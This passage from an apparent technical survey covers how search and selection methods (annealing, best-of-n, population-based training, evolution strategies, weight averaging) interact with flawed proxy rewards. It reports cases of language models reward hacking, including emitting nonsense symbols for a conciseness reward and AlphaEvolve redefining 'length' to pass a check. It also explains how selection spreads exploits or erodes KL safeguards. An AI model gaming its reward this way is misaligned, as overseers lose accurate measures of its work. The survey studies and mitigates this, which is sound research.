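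The first premise fails here because the proxy gives its highest score to the worst peak. The second is only partly right. Moving from the modest peak to the good one was worthwhile, but the search that got stuck immediately still did better than the one that reached the proxy's global optimum.

The search's success wasn't due to its moderate temperature. The next table shows the share of time annealing would spend on each peak if it ran indefinitely at a fixed temperature, leaving out time spent on slopes and in valleys.

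| Temperature | Modest | Good | False | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 29% | 52% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 9% | 21% | 70% | −0.18 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 8% | 90% | −0.72 |

The good peak is never the most common location. The search at 0.15 ended there because it ran out of steps before crossing the second valley. If the false peak had been in the middle, the search would have found the false peak first.

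A reference policy can make this lucky result stable. Suppose the reference policy produces the modest solution 90% of the time, the good one 10% of the time and the false one once in a million. The optimal policy then makes the good solution the most likely for every β between about 0.10 and 0.36. At β = 0.15, it produces the good solution 93% of the time and the false one 3%. But if the reference policy produced the false solution 1% of the time, no value of β would make the good one the most likely. So the advice to explore moderately depends on the reference policy rarely producing the false solution.

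### Restarts

A different way out of a local optimum is to run the search many times from random starting points and keep the best result. In the three-peak landscape, suppose that each run climbs to the modest peak with probability 0.6, the good one with probability 0.39 and the false one with probability 0.01. If the proxy picks the winner among n runs, the expected true reward is

3 × 0.99ⁿ − 0.6ⁿ − 1

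This is 1.37 for one run and peaks at 1.78 for six. It falls to 0.10 for 100 runs and −0.98 for 500, by which point at least one run has almost certainly found the false peak. The third premise therefore fails too, because keeping the best solution so far protects against a loss only if "best" is judged by the true reward.

The same calculation works for best-of-n sampling in general. *Whether or Where?* (2026) points out that the result depends on the reward model only through one curve, the average true reward of responses at each proxy rank. By labeling a single pool of samples, developers can estimate how best-of-n would do for any n up to the size of the pool. Rescaling the proxy scores doesn't change the result as long as the order stays the same, so it doesn't matter whether the false peak scores 1.81 or 300. Rescaling does affect annealing, because the chance of crossing a valley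 depends on its depth. However, the pool has to be large enough to include the exploit. If 1% of responses are exploits, a pool of 50 samples has a 61% chance of containing none, and the curve would then look safe.

Restarts become useful again if someone checks the results. All the runs, however many there are, end at only three different solutions, so three reliable labels are enough to pick the good one, and more runs can then only help. The classical advice to search widely is sound when a better judge than the proxy chooses among the candidates, or while the proxy still ranks the available solutions correctly, as it does for the modest and good peaks.

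### The optimizer's curse

Picking the best of several runs causes problems even where there is no false peak. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that even when our estimates of several options are unbiased, the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than estimated, because an option is more likely to come out on top if its error happened to be positive.

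Suppose developers train n policies that differ only in their random seeds and are all equally good. They score each with a noisy evaluation whose errors are Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The winner's score then exceeds its true value by σ times the average maximum of n standard Gaussian draws:

| Runs compared | Average inflation of the winner's score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 4 | 1.03σ |
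| 16 | 1.77σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |

If a measured win rate has a standard error of two percentage points, the best of 16 equally good runs will look, on average, about 3.5 points better than it is. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the general bound σ√(2 ln n), where σ is the standard error and n is the number of runs. The bound is close to the actual average only when n is very large. For four runs, it gives 1.67σ.

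In this example, the choice does no harm because every run was equally good. The harm comes from believing the inflated estimate, for instance by crediting the gain to a new training method. The inflation is smaller when the options really differ, but it doesn't disappear. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time, but its estimate still exceeds its true value by 0.54σ on average. Smith and Winkler originally reported this figure as 0.22σ and corrected it in 2007, attributing the mistake to an error in their simulation.

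Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment that pulls each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and pulls noisier estimates further. If all the estimates are equally noisy and start from the same expectation, the adjustment corrects the winner's score, which guards against disappointment, but it leaves the ranking unchanged, so the search can still choose a false peak.

### Keeping a change if it scores better

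*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this inflation in a modern form of hill climbing. A Qwen model read its current instructions and some of its failures, then wrote four new versions of the instructions. The loop scored these on a small set of test items and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang set aside 600 other items to measure real accuracy.

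In the pre-registered runs, the final score exceeded real accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 items for selection, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. A larger selection set led to better instructions on a question-classification task but not on school mathematics, so a more accurate score didn't always come with better instructions.

Independent noise can make a loop like this one get worse, although noise alone does not make best-of-n decline. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of the new versions in Hu and Tang's experiments were real improvements. Suppose that every rewrite lowers accuracy by one point and that each comparison has an independent error with a standard deviation of five points. The best of four rewrites will then appear to be an improvement 89% of the time. If the loop draws fresh test items in every round, it loses almost 18 points over 20 rounds, even though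 each accepted change appears to be a gain.

One remedy is to demand a larger gain. If the true effects of rewrites are Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the noise has standard deviation e, the best threshold for a single round is

−μe²/s²

With μ = −1, s = 2 and e = 5, the loop should accept a rewrite only if it appears to gain more than 6.25 points. In complete runs, though, none of the stricter rules that Hu and Tang tried reliably beat the simple rule. Real loops tend to reuse the same test items, so a version that got a lucky score on them is hard to beat. Hu and Tang suggest that this difficulty may itself act as a threshold, which could also lock in a version that won partly by luck. A decline like the one in the calculation appeared in their exploratory runs but not in the pre-registered ones.

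Scoring on fresh items is a more dependable way to correct the reported gain. When Hu and Tang scored the first and last versions on 64 items that the loop had never used, the average bias disappeared, although a single estimate was still off by about six points. This corrects only for luck, because fresh items drawn from a flawed proxy would share its flaws.

### Tabu search

Annealing has no memory, so it can return to the same local optimum many times. Tabu search, which Fred Glover introduced in the 1980s, keeps a list of solutions it has recently visited or moves it has recently made. At each step it goes to the best neighbour that the list doesn't forbid, even if the score falls. In the three-peak landscape it would walk down from the modest peak, because the list forbids going back, and continue over the good peak to the false one. Song and colleagues gave their models a bonus for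 rarely tried answers, which is a softer version of the same idea.

A list of forbidden solutions is unlikely to keep a policy away from known exploits, because an exploit is usually a family of similar responses. If a reward model overrates a false claim, banning one sentence that contains it leaves thousands of paraphrases with nearly the same score. Banning a type of exploit works better, but closing two flaws only led Beigi and colleagues' coding model to exploit the third.

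### Surrogates with some real evaluations

Engineers faced the problem of learned objectives long before language models. A realistic simulation of airflow over a wing can take hours, and an evolutionary algorithm needs thousands of evaluations. Such an algorithm keeps a population of designs and creates each new generation by altering and combining the highest-scoring ones. To save time, engineers train a surrogate, a faster model that predicts the simulation's result. Yaochu Jin surveyed these methods in *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* (2005) and *Surrogate-Assisted Evolutionary Computation* (2011).

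The main danger is a false optimum, a design that the surrogate rates highly and the simulation would not. Jin's surveys therefore treat occasional use of the real objective as part of the algorithm, under the name of evolution control. A typical version runs as follows:

1. Simulate an initial set of designs and train the surrogate on the results.
2. Create many new designs and score them all with the surrogate.
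3. Simulate a few of them, add the results to the data and retrain the surrogate.
4. Choose the parents of the next generation and return to step 2.

An alternative is to use only the surrogate for several generations and then simulate an entire generation. The algorithm can do these full simulations more often when the surrogate's predictions are poor.

The choice of which designs to simulate affects whether flaws in the surrogate are found. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 new designs exploit a flaw in the surrogate and that only 20 can be simulated. A random sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of including at least one of the ten. If the flawed designs have the highest predicted scores, simulating the top 20 catches all of them. In the three-peak landscape, the first simulation would test the false peak and return −1. Retraining on that result would improve the surrogate, and the second simulation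 would test the good peak and return 2.

Simulating only the designs that the surrogate rates highest never corrects its underestimates of other designs. The 2011 survey therefore also discusses simulating the designs whose predictions are most uncertain, and many algorithms combine predicted performance and uncertainty into an optimistic score.

Surrogate-based search resembles preference training more closely than annealing does, and it suggests spending part of the labelling budget on the responses that the reward model currently scores highest. In a run of 102,400 rollouts, labelling the top 1% would take about 1,000 labels. The comparison is imperfect because a simulator usually returns consistent, reliable results, while human labellers disagree with one another and can miss a subtle exploit. If they approve of the exploit, retraining on their labels strengthens the reward model's mistake.

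### Surrogates with no further evaluations

Sometimes new designs can't be tested during the search, because each test means synthesising a protein or building an aircraft. Offline model-based optimisation tries to find better designs using only a fixed set whose scores have already been measured. The obvious method is to train a surrogate to predict the scores, then use its gradient to change a design in small steps that raise the predicted score. As with a reward model, this tends to lead to unfamiliar designs whose scores the surrogate overestimates.

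Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train the surrogate to resist this. During training, they start from designs in the data and climb the current surrogate for a fixed number of steps. They then adjust the surrogate to reduce

prediction error on the data + α × (average score of the designs found by climbing − average score of the designs in the data)

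The second term resembles the one in Xu and colleagues' pessimistic reward model, but it uses the design at the end of a climb instead of the highest-scoring of 64 responses. The method produces its final design by starting from the best design in the data and climbing the finished surrogate for a limited number of steps.

In the three-peak example, suppose the data contains a modest design with a measured score of 1 and a good design with a score of 1.8, while the surrogate predicts 3 for the false design, which nobody has measured. Assume that the prediction error is the sum of squared errors and that the surrogate can set each score separately. As long as the false design has the highest prediction, the climb ends there and the second term lowers that prediction, with no measured score to limit the drop. Once the prediction falls below that of the good design, the climb ends at the good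 design, and the second term starts to narrow the gap between the predictions for the two measured designs. These settle at 1 + α/4 for the modest design and 1.8 − α/4 for the good one. With α = 0.4, they are 1.1 and 1.7, so the good design still ranks higher. With α = 1.6, both are 1.4, so the surrogate no longer ranks one above the other.

Without new evaluations, an algorithm can tell a false peak from a real one only by assuming something about how the objective behaves outside the data.

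Trabucco and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a large enough α keeps the surrogate's average prediction for the designs the search is moving towards below their true average. Their method also outperformed several earlier ones on tasks including robot bodies, robot controllers and superconducting materials. The researchers could not make the proposed superconductors, so another learned model scored them. As in the gold-reward experiments, that result measures agreement with a second proxy.

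### Heuristics in language-model search

Several recent methods apply evolution and annealing to a language model's responses without changing its weights. For each method, the important question is whether the results were checked against anything independent of the search objective.

*MEMETRON* (Nguyen and Tulabandhula, 2025) starts with 16 responses to a question. A reward model, PairRM, compares responses in pairs and picks the winners, and the language model merges two winners into a new response. An annealing stage then repeatedly asks the model to improve each new response, occasionally accepting a version with a lower score. (The printed acceptance rule has the wrong sign, so taken literally it would accept every worse response.) After three generations on 100 questions, scores had risen by an average of 11.8 points, and the rise was statistically significant for 93 questions.

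PairRM both guided this search and measured its success, so the experiment shows that the search raises PairRM's score but not whether readers would prefer the answers. The claim that the search outperforms best-of-16 sampling is also weak, because under the stated settings its three generations can draw over 1,100 additional responses. If scores were Gaussian, taking the best of that many samples instead of 16 would raise the top score from 1.8 to about 3.3 standard deviations above the mean. Nguyen and Tulabandhula also suggest running the search deliberately to expose flaws in a reward model, which avoids the problem.

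Jajal, Thiruvathukal and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Evolutionary Algorithms*, did something similar with image generators, which turn random noise into a picture. They evolved the starting noise and reported results on the same scores that the search had optimised. One objective was to make the image file small. The most successful method produced files averaging 18 kilobytes, compared with 67 under random search. When the researchers looked at the pictures, they found that many, though the best in the experiment by file size, had lost essential parts of what the prompt asked for.

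*Reward Steering with Evolutionary Heuristics for Decoding-time Alignment* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called Darwin. To explore, Darwin has the language model rewrite the user's instruction in five ways and answer each version. To exploit, it pauses every 40 tokens and replaces the lowest-scoring unfinished answers with copies of the highest-scoring ones. The reward model always scores answers against the original instruction, so answers to a rewrite that strays from the subject should score poorly. GPT-4, rather than the reward model, then judged the finished answers by comparing them with a fixed set of its own. The table gives win rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with the same number of parallel answers in each row.

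| Method | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-15 | 30.7% | 29.9% |
| Replacement without rewriting | 27.2% | 32.6% |
| Darwin, three rounds | 33.9% | 30.5% |

Darwin has the highest unadjusted win rate, but its answers were about 9% longer than best-of-15's. After adjusting for length, its lead over best-of-15 is only 0.6 points, and the version without rewriting does better than Darwin. Chance could easily produce a 0.6-point gap on a benchmark of 805 questions. The answers were judged by GPT-4 rather than by people, and GPT-4 may share some preferences with the reward model.

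A separate judge can still detect overoptimisation that the search objective would not show. When Hung and colleagues replaced their 8-billion-parameter reward model with a weaker 2-billion-parameter one, the length-adjusted win rate of best-of-5 fell from 26.6% to 25.6%. The win rate of Darwin, a more elaborate search, fell much further, from 27.0% to 21.2%.

Part of that loss may come from scoring unfinished answers, which are harder to judge than complete ones. With the larger reward model, replacing answers every 80 tokens instead of every 40 raised Darwin's adjusted win rate from 27.0% to 29.0%. Hung and colleagues attribute the gain to steadier scores on longer fragments. But the longer interval also means fewer rounds of selection, which could explain the gain too, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

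## Populations of models: population-based training and evolution strategies

Darwin copies promising answers and leaves the model's weights unchanged, while other methods apply selection to whole models. In population-based training, several models train in parallel and strong ones replace weak ones. Evolution strategies add random noise to a model's weights and move the weights towards the noisy versions that scored well.

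### How population-based training works

Every training run depends on hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate or the size of an entropy bonus. Developers usually fix them in advance. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, proposed adjusting them during the run. Their method starts a population of models with different hyperparameters and repeats four steps:

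1. Each member trains for a while with ordinary gradient updates.
2. The method gives each member a score, called its fitness, which can differ from the objective that the members train on.
3. Each member in the bottom 20% copies the weights and hyperparameters of a random member of the top 20%.
4. The new copy multiplies each hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2 and resumes training.

Jaderberg and colleagues call the third step "exploit" and the fourth "explore". "Copying" is a safer name for the third step, because "exploit" could be confused with exploiting a flawed reward, which is unrelated.

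They compared the method with the same number of separate runs whose hyperparameters stayed at their random starting values. The method raised the best agent's average score from 93% to 106% of human performance on a set of 3D navigation and memory tasks, and from 147% to 181% on four Atari games. On the 3D tasks, copying only the weights or only the hyperparameters worked worse than copying both.

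### How copying removes variety

When a member copies another, its own line of descent ends permanently. In the Atari experiment and another on image generation, every final member descended from the same initial one. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute this to greedy selection, although distinct groups survived for a long time before one took over.

Chance alone could have led to a single ancestor taking over. The image experiment had 45 members and about 200 rounds of scoring. If all the members had been equally good and ranked only by noise, one ancestor's line would have taken over after roughly 150 rounds on average. So the takeover is weak evidence that the winning line was the best one.

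Members with a common ancestor differ because they continue training with different hyperparameters. But if the ancestor had stopped producing the rarer of two good solutions, its descendants will rarely produce it either. The population can therefore keep exploring new hyperparameters while the diversity of its solutions is low. Larger populations lose this diversity more slowly. Jaderberg and colleagues got erratic and sometimes poor results with 10 or fewer members and consistent gains with 20 to 40. An archive that reserves places for different kinds of solution would prevent one lineage from taking over.

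Greedy selection can also favour the wrong hyperparameters. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that good hand-tuned schedules keep the learning rate high for much of the run. Lowering it early tends to bring a quick gain, so selection favours members that do this, and they end up performing worse than a single well-tuned run.

### Which score does the selecting

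Jaderberg and colleagues designed population-based training for cases where the training objective differs from the real goal. In their toy example, the true score of a point (x, y) is 1.2 − x² − y², so the best point is (0, 0). Two members start at (0.9, 0.9), and one trains on 1.2 − x² while the other trains on 1.2 − y². Trained separately, each member corrects only one coordinate and ends with a true score of 0.39. With population-based training, the member with the lower true score moves to the other's position every four steps and continues from there in roughly its own direction. The pair reaches the optimum because progress on the two coordinates adds up.

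This works because the true score determines which members copy which. If each member were scored on its own training objective instead, it would have the maximum score of 1.2 at the point where it got stuck, so there would be no reason to copy.

If fitness is the training proxy, copying spreads exploits. An exploit with a 10% chance of turning up in a single run would appear in about two of 20 independent runs, and the developers could still use the others. In a population of 20, the chance that at least one member finds it is 88%. If that member then ranks first, and each of the four lowest members has a one-in-four chance of copying it, an average of two members carry the exploit after one round. If carriers keep outranking the rest, their number grows to about 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 over the next five rounds. Jaderberg and colleagues describe the same process as a benefit in games, where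 a lucky discovery by one agent quickly reaches the others.

Selecting on the proxy can also remove safeguards. A KL penalty lowers the proxy reward a policy can reach, so if the penalty's strength β can vary across the population, selection will tend to favor members with a smaller β. Ten successive cuts of 20% would reduce β from 0.04 to about 0.004.

A second proxy helps if its errors differ from those of the first. In the image experiment, Jaderberg and colleagues selected population members with one image classifier and reported results with another, to avoid overfitting the reported measure. The selection score rose from 6.39 to 6.80 and the reported score from 6.45 to 6.89, so the reported score rose by at least as much. But both scores use the same formula, so exploiting a flaw in it would have raised both.

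Held-out human judgements come closest to the true reward, but they are expensive and noisy. Suppose people compare 200 of each member's responses with those of a fixed opponent. Each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Two members would be ranked correctly almost every time if their true win rates differ by 15 points, but only about two times in three if they differ by 2. Developers could therefore reliably remove members that are much worse than the rest, but not choose between similar ones. Judging 20 members in each of 200 rounds would take 800,000 comparisons, while judging them every 20 rounds would take 40,000. Since an exploit can reach the whole population in six rounds, developers who check less often need to keep older checkpoints to return to. They also need fresh comparisons for the final result, because of the optimizer's curse.

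### Use on language models

Researchers have rarely applied population-based training to language models. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) describe *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* as one of the first systematic studies of the method for reinforcement learning on a shared task. Their study uses verifiable rewards, and there seems to be no published test with a learned reward model.

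They trained populations of eight Qwen models, with 4 or 9 billion parameters, on logic puzzles, a mixture of academic and programming tasks, and two tool-use benchmarks. Because frequent copying reduces diversity, they made it harder to trigger. A member in the bottom quarter changes its hyperparameters if it trails the best member by more than a set margin, and copies another member's weights only if it trails by a larger margin. It can copy from an older checkpoint as well as from a current leader. The margins also guard against noise, since the puzzle validation set had only 229 problems and the score of a model that solves half of them has a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points.

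On all four benchmarks, the average member of the population did better on test problems than the average of eight independent runs with the same computing budget. When the researchers started the puzzle runs with poor hyperparameters, the population kept improving while the independent runs lost their early gains. Comparing averages somewhat favours the population, because replacing weak members automatically raises its average, while a developer with eight independent runs would keep only the best one.

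Xu, Petrenko and colleagues selected members using validation problems that no member had trained on, which guards against memorised answers. But a program scored the answers to those problems too, so a trick that fooled the program on new problems would have raised a member's fitness.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies keep one model and, at every step, build a temporary population around it by adding random noise to its weights. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2026; first released in September 2025) reported that this works for large language models with a population of only 30. Researchers had long assumed it would not, because searching billions of weights with random noise seemed hopeless.

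At each step, the method makes N copies of the model and adds different Gaussian noise to each, so copy n has the weights θ + σεₙ. It scores every copy and then updates the original:

θ ← θ + α × (1/N) × Σ Zₙεₙ

Zₙ is the copy's score measured in standard deviations from the population's average. The update moves the weights towards noise that produced above-average scores and away from noise that produced below-average ones. The main experiments used N = 30, a noise scale σ of 0.001 and a learning rate α of 0.0005.

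The rule moves θ toward higher reward without calculating a gradient. When the noise is small, a copy's reward is approximately R(θ) + σ(ε · g), where g is the gradient of R at θ. Multiplying this by ε and averaging over many draws leaves approximately σg, because the noise in different weights is uncorrelated. With larger noise, the method follows the gradient of the average reward around θ instead of the reward at θ. The method needs less memory than reinforcement learning because the computer only has to run the model and can regenerate each copy's noise from a random seed.

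### Noise in the weights and noise in the tokens

PPO and GRPO explore by sampling tokens. If each token in a 500-token response has a 0.1% chance of being an odd choice, the response has a 39% chance of containing at least one odd token. Evolution strategies instead add noise to the weights of each copy of the model once, before it starts writing. Each copy then always picks its most probable token, so its output has zero entropy, and any differences between the copies' outputs come from their weights. The model that always tells one joke and tries small changes to its weights explores in the same way.

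Credit assignment also differs between the two kinds of noise. In GRPO, a single exploit in a group of 16 responses can get an advantage of 3.9. In evolution strategies, a copy's score is an average over many prompts. With 200 prompts, an exploit that works on one raises the average by only 0.005, while an exploit that works on every prompt raises it by the full gain in reward.

*Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its method, ESRL, draws one response from each of several perturbed models, calculates group-relative advantages as GRPO does, and trains a separate student model on the responses. The reward is agreement with the majority answer, which requires no labels but is still a proxy. If 20 of 30 perturbed models make the same mistake, the student learns it.

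### Accuracy compared with GRPO

Qiu and colleagues mainly tested their method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The 2026 revision added stronger reinforcement learning baselines. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Model | Best original baseline | Best baseline after the revision | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.5 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
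| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 14.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 32.5 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 55.1 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 14.5 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 39.4 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 51.3 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies still perform best in every case, but the new baselines narrowed the gap for six of the seven models. The appendix lists default settings for these baselines, so more tuning might narrow the gap further.

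A replication suggests that tuning matters a great deal. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared the two methods on four tasks with two small models, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons. On Countdown, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached 15.2% with evolution strategies, close to the figure from Qiu and colleagues, but 37.6% with GRPO, where Qiu and colleagues had got at most 14.9%. Most of the disagreement about this model therefore comes from the GRPO runs. (Abdi and colleagues write that evolution strategies came within 3 to 4 points of GRPO, which this result contradicts.)

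Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found the reverse with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. After 300 steps, evolution strategies beat GRPO on all four tasks, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. Together, these studies suggest that the two methods reach similar accuracy, and that which one scores higher depends on the model and the settings.

### The conciseness experiment

The most important claim for proxy rewards is that evolution strategies are harder to hack. Qiu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to give shorter answers, running each setting four times. The reward depended on an answer's length and not its correctness, so the flaw was easy to find.

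| Method | Reward | KL divergence (nats) | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | In some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | In some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | None |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | None |
| Evolution strategies, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 | 0.274 | None |
| Evolution strategies, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 | 0.813 | None |

In the hacked runs, the model produced short strings of nonsense symbols. The averages in the first two rows exclude these runs. Evolution strategies avoided hacking without a KL penalty and reached the highest reward while moving about half as far from the starting model as the best GRPO setting did.

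The difference in reward, 0.919 against 0.911, is well within the variation between GRPO runs. The difference in KL divergence is just under two standard errors, which is suggestive for such a small sample. The absence of hacking is also uncertain, because the two settings of evolution strategies in the table amount to only eight runs. If a quarter of all such runs led to hacking, all eight would still avoid it 10% of the time.

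### Whether exploits have good neighbours

Qiu and colleagues attribute the result to a difference in what each method optimises. Evolution strategies raise the average reward of a whole neighbourhood of models, and the researchers argue that the models near a hacked one usually don't get high rewards.

The argument is easy to check on a simple landscape. Suppose that each peak in reward is a Gaussian bump with height h and width w, and that the reward depends on k directions in weight space. Averaging over noise of size σ lowers the peak to

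h × [w² / (w² + σ²)]^(k/2)

The next table uses σ = 1.

| Peak | Height | After averaging, k = 1 | After averaging, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, width 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Narrow exploit, width 0.5 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.0006 |
| Broad exploit, width 3 | 2 | 1.90 | 1.18 |

Averaging hides a narrow exploit almost completely when many directions affect the reward, even though the exploit's peak is twice as high as the honest solution's. It does not hide a broad exploit. The explanation therefore holds for narrow exploits, and its practical value depends on how many exploits are narrow.

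Nonsense symbols may well be a narrow exploit, because the model has to stop writing ordinary language to use it, but other flaws are probably broad. If a reward model overrates long or flattering answers, many small changes to the weights will make answers slightly longer or more flattering, and each of these changes will raise the score. Learned reward models have flaws of this kind, but Qiu and colleagues did not test a learned reward model.

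*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that, in mathematical reasoning, the main directions of the weight updates changed much more in runs that led to reward hacking than in clean runs. Restricting the updates to directions from a clean run delayed the hacking. This suggests that exploits and honest improvements lie in different directions, but it doesn't show how wide the region around an exploit is. A direct test would add noise to the weights of a hacked GRPO model and measure how quickly its reward falls. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have direct evidence for their account of how noise in the weights smooths the reward.

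A simpler explanation is that evolution strategies failed to discover the exploit. GRPO samples a symbol with a probability of 0.01% about once in 10,000 draws, and an update can reinforce it after a single high-scoring draw. A model that always picks its most probable token never writes that symbol until noise in the weights makes it the most probable. The experiment changed the type of noise, the way of choosing tokens and the update at once, so it can't distinguish this explanation from the one about neighbours.

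Evolution offers no general protection against reward hacking. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs and the best-scoring programs survive. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that the system often hacks its rewards. One user reported that it had invented a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for that type. AlphaEvolve selects individual programs instead of averaging over neighbours, so any protection in the conciseness experiment must have come from something other than using a population.

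### Drift and forgetting

Evolution strategies change a model's weights far more than GRPO does. After training on Countdown, Hoy and colleagues measured a distance of 87.3 from the starting weights, compared with 1.00 for GRPO. They explain this as a random walk. Most directions in weight space hardly affect the task, so the scores contain no information about them, and each update moves every weight by a random amount with variance α²/N. Over T steps and d weights, the squared distance grows to

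α²dT/N

With their settings (α = 0.00075, N = 30 and about 4 billion weights), the formula predicts a distance of 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. The measured distance after four tasks of 100 steps each was 173.0. Nearly all the movement is therefore accumulated noise rather than improvement. A population of 300 would reduce the distance by a factor of about 3.2 but require ten times as much computation per step.

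The model trained with evolution strategies moved 87 times as far in weight space as the one trained with GRPO, but its KL divergence on Countdown was smaller, at 0.21 nats against 0.38. On other tasks, evolution strategies produced the larger divergence. Training on mathematics shifted the model's answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 nats, compared with 0.01 for GRPO, although such figures varied a lot between the three seeds. So a KL divergence measured only on training prompts can be low even if the model has changed considerably on other tasks.

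Some of this drift damages existing skills. Abdi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown with evolution strategies and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning. Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10% below its best value, while under GRPO it stayed stable. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% over the four tasks with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. Instruction-following, however, improved by 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell by 1.3 with GRPO. Stopping earlier helps, since training for 100 steps per task preserved accuracy on the earlier tasks much better than training for 300.

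Qiu and colleagues suggest that models fine-tuned with evolution strategies are less likely to lose the original model's ethical safeguards. Drift on unrelated tasks is a reason to doubt this, although neither Abdi and colleagues nor Hoy and colleagues measured safety behaviour.

### Averaging weights

Developers can combine two models' weights instead of selecting one model and discarding the other. Hoy and colleagues mixed the weights of a model trained with evolution strategies and one trained with GRPO in several proportions. Accuracy never dropped sharply across the mixtures, which often matched or beat both original models.

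Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, averaged model weights to recover lost variety. They fine-tuned models of 0.5 and 2 billion parameters on worked solutions to maths problems. As training went on, pass@1 kept rising, while pass@k for larger k peaked early and then fell. They then averaged the weights of an early checkpoint and a late one. The averaged model recovered almost all of the lost pass@k and had a higher pass@1 than the late checkpoint. When a majority vote or a reward model chose among many samples on a standard maths test, the averaged model did 5 to 7% better than the late checkpoint.

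If the logits change in proportion to the weights between the two checkpoints, which is at best roughly true, averaging the weights also averages the logits. Each answer's probability is then proportional to the square root of the product of its two original probabilities. The table applies this to a problem with two correct solutions and two wrong answers. For comparison, the last column shows the late checkpoint sampled at a temperature of 2.

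| Answer | Early | Late | Averaged | Late, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common solution | 20% | 79% | 74.5% | 58.3% |
| Rarer solution | 20% | 1% | 8.4% | 6.6% |
| First wrong answer | 59.9% | 1% | 14.5% | 6.6% |
| Second wrong answer | 0.1% | 19% | 2.6% | 28.6% |

The averaged model is right 83% of the time, compared with 80% for the late checkpoint, and gives the rarer solution eight times as often. It is more accurate because the checkpoints make different mistakes, and an answer stays probable only if both support it. Raising the temperature also makes the rarer solution more common, but it does the same for the late checkpoint's own mistake, and accuracy falls to 65%. Dang and colleagues likewise found that raising the temperature increased variety but reduced accuracy, while averaging could improve both.

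Starting reinforcement learning from the averaged model also gave higher accuracy with less data than starting from either the early or the late checkpoint. Variety at the start matters because reinforcement learning doesn't restore it once it is lost, which Dang and colleagues also proved for a simple bandit.

The variety that they recovered had disappeared during supervised fine-tuning, so the experiments do not show what averaging does to a policy that has overoptimised a proxy. The same approximation gives a prediction. If the late policy is the optimum under a KL penalty, proportional to q(y)e^(r(y)/β), then averaging it with the reference policy q gives

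√(q(y) × q(y)e^(r(y)/β)) = q(y)e^(r(y)/(2β))

up to a constant. This is the optimum for a penalty twice as strong, and it requires no new training run. If an exploit has a probability of one in a million under the reference and 90% after training, averaging would reduce it to about 0.3%. An honest solution that was equally rare at the start would shrink by the same amount.

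## Novelty search and archives of diverse solutions

Population-based training can end with every member descended from one ancestor, because all members compete on a single score. Evolutionary computation has two well-known ways to avoid this. Novelty search ignores the score and selects candidates that behave unlike any seen before. MAP-Elites compares each candidate's score only with those of similar candidates. Both produce a varied collection instead of one winner, and researchers now use such collections to search for stories, images and programs.

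### Searching without the objective

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, are concerned with deceptive problems, where following a rising score leads away from the solution. They compare these to a Chinese finger trap, which opens only if you first push your fingers further in. Their method rewards a candidate for differing from earlier candidates:

novelty of x = (1/k) × (sum of the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours)

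The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of past candidates that were unusual when they appeared. Lehman and Stanley set k, the number of neighbours, to 15. The distances compare what the candidates do, not their code or weights, so researchers must choose which aspects of behaviour to record.

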